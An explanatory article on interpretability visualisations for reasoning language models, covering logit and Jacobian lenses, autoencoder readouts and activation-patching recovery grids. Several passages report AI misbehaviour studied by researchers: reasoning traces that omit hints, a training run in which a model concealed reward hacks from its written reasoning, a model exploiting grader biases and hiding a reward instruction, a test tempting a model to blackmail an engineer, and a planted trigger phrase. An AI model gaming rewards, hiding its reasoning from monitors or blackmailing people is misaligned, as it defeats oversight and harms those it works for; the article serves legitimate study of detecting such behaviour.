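# Visualisation tools for interpreting internal computation in reasoning language models

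## What a layer-by-token display shows

Visualisation tools for language models turn measurements from inside a running model into pictures. Researchers, developers and some subject specialists use them to find where in the model an answer takes shape and, when the answer is wrong, where the reasoning went wrong. Most of the pictures are grids, with the text along one axis and the model's successive processing stages along the other. Each cell holds a word or number describing the model's internal state at that point. The tools come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. They matter more now that many models write out long reasoning before they answer, because this written reasoning looks like a full account of the computation but leaves parts of it out.

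### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. The model splits its input into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a browser tool for beginners, gives the example of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers (80 in this Llama model) refine one after another. The vector that a component produces at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

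At each token position, a vector called the residual stream passes through all the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a layer with two sums, leaving out a rescaling step. These are x′ = x + attention(x) and x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′), where x is the stream as it enters the layer and x″ is the stream as it leaves. These additions make the displays possible because they let an analyst split the final prediction into contributions from single components and treat the vector at a middle layer as an early version of the final one.

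An attention head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds to the stream a blend of information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so influence in every grid runs from earlier tokens to later ones, as well as from lower layers to higher ones.

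After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The model makes a prediction this way after every token of the prompt, but only the last prediction determines what comes next. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", that prediction is "Rome". To write a longer text, the model appends the new token to the input and runs again.

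### What a chain of thought adds, and what it leaves out

If an intermediate result forms at layer 60, higher layers can use it at later positions, but layer 1 cannot, because information only moves up through the layers. The result can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it out as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. Writing intermediate text therefore lets the model carry out a longer sequence of computation than a single pass allows. This text is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by rewarding outputs that end in a correct answer.

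Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what thinking adds in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off. They cut its solutions to mathematics problems after each written step, had the model finish the solution 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The share of solutions that were more likely than not to succeed at every one of these points rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with thinking on. Du and colleagues infer that thinking helps mostly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 completions could contain its own reasoning, so a high score at the first step shows only that the model reliably reaches the right answer when it has room to reason. Testing whether it already has the answer beforehand would require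 stopping that reasoning.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with their internal states. At points along each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to decode the answer from activations; with a prompt that forced the model to answer at once; and with a second language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, the probe and the forced answer were right far earlier than the text reader. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the three methods rose at more similar rates. The paper summarises the mismatch as the difference in slope between the probe and the text reader, where zero means that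 the text and the internal state advance together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged noticeably even on the harder science questions.

The text can also leave out an influence on the answer. A common test plants a hint at some answer in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces but in none of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 95.5% of its traces and 72.5% of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching. Overall rates of faithfulness, meaning how far the text reflects what drove the answer, also depended on the counting method, with one automatic judge giving 69.7% and another 82.6%. Some of the missing information is present in the activations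 from the start. Mirtaheri and Belkin, whose work is reviewed in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would use a hint as well as a language model did after reading the whole trace.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for "reward hacks", or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hack-related wording in the reasoning became 61% rarer, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the fuller passage from Google's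 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which reports that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and was not used for any production model, and at its end the reasoning still disclosed nearly two thirds of the hacks. But anyone who judged progress by the text would have seen an improvement. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Such results are the practical argument for looking at activations as well as words.

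### The anatomy of a grid

In the grid that Lincroft and colleagues use, each row is a token position and each column is a layer; many research plots swap the two. A row shows how the state at one token changes with depth, and a column shows the states at every token in one layer. Some grids list individual attention heads instead of layers. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, too many to give each its own row, so some displays pool them. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) divides each chain into four phases and plots the internal state against depth for each phase. A companion plot has one line for the internal state and another for the visible text. The two lines followed more similar paths where the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end of the chain.

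The colour of each cell represents a number. If the cell also contains a word, the number is usually that word's probability, its rank, or the entropy, which measures how widely the model's prediction is spread over different words. Quantities that can be negative need two colours, one for values above zero and one for values below. It helps to check the legend before interpreting the pattern, because many plotting programs stretch the scale to fit the largest value present, so the darkest cell may represent 0.9 in one picture and 0.09 in the next.

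The meaning of a number in the display depends on how the experimenter obtained it. A readout translates an activation into words or named features without changing the model's run, and shows what an observer can decode at that point. The best-known readout, the logit lens, applies the unembedding step to a middle layer as if it were the last. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues read the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20 and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

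Recovery instead measures how much the model's answer depends on a given state. It requires a clean run, which shows the behaviour under study, and a closely matched corrupted run, which does not. Activation patching copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and recovery is the share of the difference between the two outputs that the copy restores. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the "Tower" state into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although the top word in that state's readout cell was "France". A readout grid and a recovery grid can differ in this way and both be correct, because the first shows which words the state resembles and the second shows how the state affects the output.

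Patching is slow because every cell needs its own run, so a model with 80 layers and a text of 500 tokens require 40,000 runs. Attribution estimates the same kind of dependence from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. A common score multiplies each activation by its gradient, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every cell. The score estimates how much of the output an activation accounts for, assuming the output changes linearly with the activation. That assumption is exact only for very small changes, and replacing a whole activation is a large change. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat gradient scores as a quick way to rank candidates before patching the best ones.

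The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens in 2020, and in the same year Vig and colleagues measured the effects of interventions on the internal components of language models. In 2022 Meng and colleagues patched activations systematically across layers and token positions to find where a model retrieves a stored fact, a procedure they named causal tracing. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which replace the grid with a network of features and estimated influences. For years most of these methods required programming. Transformer Explainer ran a live model in the browser, but it used the small GPT-2 and did not support interventions. In 2026 PatchLens ran much larger models on remote servers and let users patch activations by dragging one cell onto another. Boppana and colleagues and Du and colleagues also released browser viewers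 for their data on reasoning traces that year.

### Three ways for reasoning to lose support

A location in the model or a written step supports an answer if changing it changes the answer. People who say that a failed chain of thought "loses support" at some point may mean quite different faults. One example is a word problem in which a jacket costs 50 euros, a later sentence applies a 20% discount, and the model answers 50.

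The discount may be missing from the internal states where the model works out the price. The token "20" is in the prompt and has its own row, so the fault would be that no attention head carried the discount to the positions that needed it. A readout grid would show this as a row for the calculation in which no layer has any trace of the discount. Such a row is weak evidence, however, because the readout method may miss information that is present. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary probes, which use one token's activation at a time, predicted the final answer hardly better than chance, while probes that pooled activations across positions succeeded on the same models.

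The discount may also be present in the cells without affecting the answer. To detect this, an analyst needs a readout that finds the discount and a patch to the same cells, from a matched run with a 30% discount, that leaves the answer unchanged. Both are needed because the readout cannot show whether the model uses the discount, and the patch might have no effect because the cells never held that information. This is why Zhang and colleagues pair probing with a causal test. An attribution map can suggest where to patch first.

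The remaining fault is in the text. If the model had written "20% off 50 is 45", the step would not follow from its premises, and a grid of layers and tokens would not reveal the error. A display for this fault shows the written steps, each judged valid or invalid by a person, a proof checker or another model. These judgements don't show whether the answer depended on a step, because a model can write a false line and then not use it. Du and colleagues measure that dependence by resampling. In one geometry solution, they found two self-checks with nearly the same wording. One did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the other, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

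Language models that read the reasoning were poor at telling such steps apart. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues trained a model specifically for the task. It came close to that maximum on solutions with a wrong final answer, but recovered only a small part of the signal on solutions with a correct one. The written text is therefore a better guide to which steps made a failed solution go wrong than to which steps a successful solution depended on.

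## Displays that read a model's intermediate states as words

A model's intermediate states are vectors, each several thousand numbers long. An analyst can't tell just by looking at them whether, for example, information about a discount reached the position where the model calculated a price. Several tools turn these vectors into words. Most use the model's own vocabulary, while others use a separately learned dictionary of labels or a second model trained to write descriptions.

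### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If h is the vector at some layer and token position, and W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token, the readout is

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The norm step divides h by the root mean square of its entries, so the vector's overall size does not matter (many models also apply learned scaling factors). Multiplying by W gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when h points in a similar direction to that token's row of W. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. In a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

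Repeating this at every layer and position fills a grid, usually with the top-ranked token in each cell. The grid takes little compute to produce, because a single run of the model supplies the vectors for all the cells. Each cell shows what the model would predict as the next token if all the later layers added nothing, so the cells for "Tower" show predictions of what follows "Tower".

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it well, the model has to identify the spider and then recall its eight legs. At the final token, the lens at first showed filler words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

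The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same coordinates as the last layer. This is roughly true of later layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. It is often false of earlier layers, and the lens then produces gibberish. Gibberish in the early layers of a grid may therefore be due to a poor decoder and not a lack of information in those layers.

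### Searching a grid for a missing digit

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that builds on this readout and needs no programming. Its heatmap has a column for each token position and a row for each layer, the reverse of the PatchLens layout, with the input at the bottom and the prediction at the top. Darker blue means a higher probability. Users can instead colour the cells by entropy, or by how much the attention or feed-forward block contributed at that layer. They can also decode a block's update on its own, before the model adds it to the residual stream.

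Models such as Llama and Mistral use one matrix (W_in) to turn tokens into vectors and another (W_out) to turn vectors back into tokens. InTraVisTo's default decoder blends the two by depth, using (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out at layer l of L. This makes the lower rows easier to read, though the words at the very bottom are largely the input tokens.

The tool's other view is a Sankey diagram, a flow chart whose bands vary in width. It starts from the prediction and works downwards, splitting the flow at each junction in proportion to the lengths of the vectors that meet there. If a feed-forward block adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 9, the block receives 10% of the flow. The diagram then divides the attention share among earlier positions according to the layer's average attention weights. Length is a crude measure of influence, because a vector's effect on the answer also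 depends on its direction.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate both views on an error. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to write 13843234 in reverse. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, with a 3 as the sixth digit where there should be an 8. In the column behind that digit, the probability of the top token jumps one layer later than it does for the correct digits, and the upper cells are paler. A user looking for the missing 8 finds nothing useful in the attention updates, but the feed-forward update in the fourth-last layer decodes to "8". Brunello and colleagues infer that the model probably computed the right digit there but failed to carry it through to the later layers. The flow diagram adds little, since it gives that block 1.7% of the flow and the other contributions at the same layer at least 1.8%.

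InTraVisTo also lets the user edit a cell. The tool measures how far the vector extends along the direction for "3", removes that component, and adds the same amount along the direction for "8". After this edit, the model wrote 432348313, with the 8 in the right place and an extra 3 at the end. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the edited vector, which the network would not have produced itself, disturbed the later tokens through attention.

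The edit would probably have fixed the digit even if the model had never computed an 8, because adding a token's direction to the residual stream directly raises that token's score. A user who knows the right answer and searches dozens of cells under several decoders also has a fair chance of finding it somewhere, especially when the prompt contains the same digit. It would help to know how often the column shows digits that are neither the model's answer nor the correct one.

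### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the assumption of shared coordinates with a measurement. If someone nudges the vector at a middle layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit of a very small change in the j-th number of the middle one. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, computed Jacobians on 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each and averaged them over samples and positions. This gives one matrix J per layer, and the readout becomes

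p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt depends on how the model is using a concept in that prompt. The average keeps what holds across contexts, which is how a given activation generally affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, shows why later words matter with the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" at the name, before the text indicates whether a sport will be needed. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens that includes effects on later words can detect it. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the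 Anthropic paper's tests.

On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

A third method, the tuned lens, trains a translator for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the other two, which makes it less useful for finding hidden steps. On one question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts with known unspoken intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and substantial for arithmetic.

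Their interactive display prints the top word in each cell of a grid and lets the user pin a word to see its rank at every layer and position. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting. As it wrote out the numbers, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the grid. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to showing the next token. Any steps the model doesn't write out are therefore most likely to be visible in the layers between.

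### Whether the words carry silent steps

A word can appear in a cell without contributing to the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such a word to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this possibility by swapping words inside the model. The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name was in the prompt or the answer.

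Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has computed the answer. If the direction for a step such as "spider" contained a little of the answer "8", so that the swap edited the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

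The lens can show the intermediate results of a longer calculation in sequence. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the model's depth. The next intermediate result, 42, ranked first about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Activation patching had effects at the same depths.

The swaps were less reliable when the researchers applied the same edit to many questions. They replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so the sequence of 21, 42 and 49 is weaker evidence than it seems that these grids reveal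 a model's arithmetic.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected tasks such as judging sentiment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this difference to the written steps replacing work that the model would otherwise do internally. If so, a reasoning model's grid may show fewer hidden steps simply because the model has written them out.

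### Independent reproductions

Anthropic invited Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work and shared a draft in advance. The review appeared alongside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 text samples. Nanda reports that the core claims held up; for example, the team could read and swap intermediate steps in multilingual prompts.

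The results that matter most for silent reasoning were less clear. The arithmetic and rhyme-planning results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs, such as France and Paris, where editing one partly edits the other. The evidence that models use these words in multi-step reasoning therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

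*JLence*, a small personal code repository, reports a reproduction on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On a question asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, six layers before the logit lens did. However, swapping France for China in the instruction-tuned version of that model failed a control test, because it also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing. The edit therefore affected more than the concept it targeted. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports no success on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

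Anyone can now run the lens on dozens of open models through Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Researchers have also begun to use the lens to label directions instead of cells. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, describes each direction by the few vocabulary words that best reconstruct it.

All of these readouts can show only entries in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", meaning hidden instructions in a text that a model reads, is two words, so it can appear only as separate entries that the reader must connect. A cell that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found these tokens high in the readout on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, which an English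 vocabulary with no such tokens could not have displayed. When the researchers pushed the activations away from those tokens' directions, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often.

### Features and written descriptions

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary instead of using the model's vocabulary. It is a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Neuronpedia gives each feature a dashboard, which typically shows a short label, the words the feature makes more likely, and the passages that activate it most strongly, with the relevant tokens shaded. The site also hosts attribution graphs.

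The label on a dashboard is a hypothesis about what the example passages have in common, whereas a lens takes its words directly from the model's vocabulary. The dictionary can represent things that have no one-word name, including much of the grammatical information that the Jacobian lens leaves out, but it can have gaps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it. Automated investigators using a sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the general idea of a biased grader.

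The same researchers at Anthropic also developed a readout that produces paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to reconstruct the activation, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% would mean always guessing the average activation. Each version reads a single layer, so the display is a text with a description for each token rather than a grid. Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced the method on Neuronpedia in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

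Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes to something clumsy. Because "mouse" was also the word they hoped to see, the edit may simply have made the model more likely to output that word.

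In another test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit doesn't mention odd or even numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

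The training does not require the descriptions to be true, and they contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than names or supposed quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check them by other means.

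### Information that is represented and information that is used

An activation represents information if an observer can decode it, and the model uses that information if its output depends on it. A readout can show information that the model does not use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

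The model needs information about the language to continue the text, so it must also hold that information in another form. The word in the cell was accurate in both tasks, but only the answer to the question about the author depended on it. It is uncertain how general this separation is. In the small models that *JLence* covers, the same swap also turned the continuation into French.

A readout can miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from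 46 to 65. An analyst who saw only the first grid would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking line length.

Written descriptions can miss things as well. In a test that tempts Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of tokens right next to such statements did not mention the suspicion.

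## Recovery grids for a single prediction

Readouts do not show which states an answer depends on. Activation patching tests the states one at a time, and each resulting score fills one cell of a recovery grid.

### The patching procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the method as a short sequence of steps. For a grid of layers and token positions, the steps are:

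1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, and save the activation in every cell.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its scores for both answers.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation in one cell with the saved clean one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
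5. Record the scores for both answers again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other cell.

Patching reveals only the components that treat the two prompts differently, so the choice of prompts determines what the grid can show. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", swapping the Colosseum for another landmark shows where the model processes the landmark, while changing "city" to "country" shows where it determines which fact to recall. A component that detects that the answer must be a place may score zero even if it is essential to both prompts.

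The prompts also need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged inputs, limits patching to replaced and misspelt words because dropping words or adding distracting ones would shift all the later positions.

Finally, the model should answer both prompts correctly. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) patched models that answer questions about images. Each pair of runs used the same question, such as whether one object is left or right of another, and two images with the objects' positions swapped. If the model fails on the clean image, there is no correct behaviour to restore. If it fails on the corrupted image, it already gives the clean answer, so a patch has nothing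 to change.

This requirement makes wrong answers harder to investigate, since the analyst needs a closely matched prompt that the model gets right. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) creates such pairs by adding typos to GSM8K mathematics questions. The clean run uses the original question, and the corrupted run uses the version with typos. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching a single layer gave the highest recovery at layer 23 (82.1%) and the lowest at layer 47, the last layer (26.2%).

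### The recovery score

Written as a formula, the score in each cell is

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer. It is usually the logit difference, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). A difference of d makes "Paris" e^d times as likely as "Rome", so a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 after the patch. Then

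recovery = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

"Paris" is now about 12 times as likely as "Rome", so the preference has switched even though the score is below 1. The switch happens when M passes zero, which in this example is at a recovery score of one third. Another pair would switch at a different score, so a cell's colour does not show whether the answer changed.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that M is 0.3 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch. Then

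recovery = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0

This patch moved the output by only 0.4 logits, less than a tenth of the shift in the first example. Its cell would still be far brighter, because the model slightly preferred "Paris" in both runs and the gap between them was very small.

Such pairs also distort averages. The mean of the two scores above is 1.38, which looks like more than full recovery. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) avoids this by averaging before dividing. For the invented pairs, this gives (4.5 + 0.4) / (6 + 0.2), or 0.79. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which examines models that rank search results, uses a score from Polyakov and colleagues that replaces the denominator with √(1 + gap²). With this score, the first pair gets 0.74 and the second 0.39.

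Other researchers drop the pairs with small gaps. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) required a gap of more than 0.5, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs in one task. Filtering is simple, but the grid then describes only the prompts on which the two runs clearly differ.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

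A negative score means the patch moved the output further from the clean answer than it was in the corrupted run. A score above 1 means the patched model favours the clean answer more strongly than the clean run did. This can happen when some components in the clean run raise the answer's score and others lower it, and the patch restores mainly those that raise it.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret negative cells. Datta and colleagues asked models to count letters, such as the p's in "apple". In Qwen2.5-3B, one attention head in the final layer had a recovery of about −10% to −15%, which they took as a sign that the head suppresses the correct count. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase its developers had planted in the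 training data. Patching the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers one at a time gave scores of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these scores to a mismatch between the clean output of one block and the corrupted activations around it, rather than to the blocks suppressing French.

A negative cell alone cannot show which explanation is right. Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues also found that the final layer's attention heads took about 9% of the probability away from the correct count. However, that evidence comes from cases where the model answered wrongly, while their patching used only pairs in which the clean run favoured the correct answer.

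Some displays hide these distinctions by clipping scores to between 0 and 1. A suppressing head then looks the same as an irrelevant one, and the invented score of 2.0 looks like full recovery. Colours can also mislead readers who compare papers, because Stöhr and colleagues use red for heads that restore the clean answer, whereas Datta and colleagues use green for those and red for heads that make the answer worse. Stöhr and colleagues' scores range from −0.28 to 1.0 in Gemma3 but only from −0.08 to 0.26 in InternVL3.5, so giving each heatmap its own colour scale would make very different scores look equally strong.

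Averaging can also make a grid look brighter. Datta and colleagues weight each score by its own size so that many near-zero scores don't dilute a few strong ones. For example, the made-up scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.37 and a weighted mean of 0.75.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made recovery heatmaps widely known through its causal tracing experiments. The experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The corrupted run used the same prompts, with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here "Space Needle". Each heatmap cell showed the rise in the right answer's probability, not the share of the gap recovered. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most effective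 single state regained 8.7 of them.

The heatmap had two bright areas, one in the last layers at the final token, as expected, and the other in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. When Meng and colleagues patched the components separately at the subject's last token, patching the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and patching attention only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing scores did not predict which layer was best to edit to change a fact.

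In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated this kind of experiment with different ways of corrupting the prompt, measuring the output and grouping the layers, and found that all three choices changed the resulting grid.

### Noise or a different prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Patching GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

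One likely reason for the difference is that noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred during training, so it may disrupt more than the information under study. Zhang and Nanda examined sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a group of attention heads copies the correct name to the output. In clean prompts, these heads gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, their attention was split between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct this group's attention then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas under replacement it recovered all of it.

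Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend replacement, and Kulumba and colleagues give a more recent reason for it. In 6 of 10 test cases, noise made their model produce degenerate text such as repeated characters and HTML tags. They repeated the measurements with common English words in place of the Latin phrase. From layer 7 onwards, the recovery scores at the last token agreed to within about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues argue that noise prevented later heads from combining the restored state with information from the phrase's other tokens, which they still needed to do. A dark cell in the early layers can therefore mean that the corruption damaged the run too badly for the model to use the restored state.

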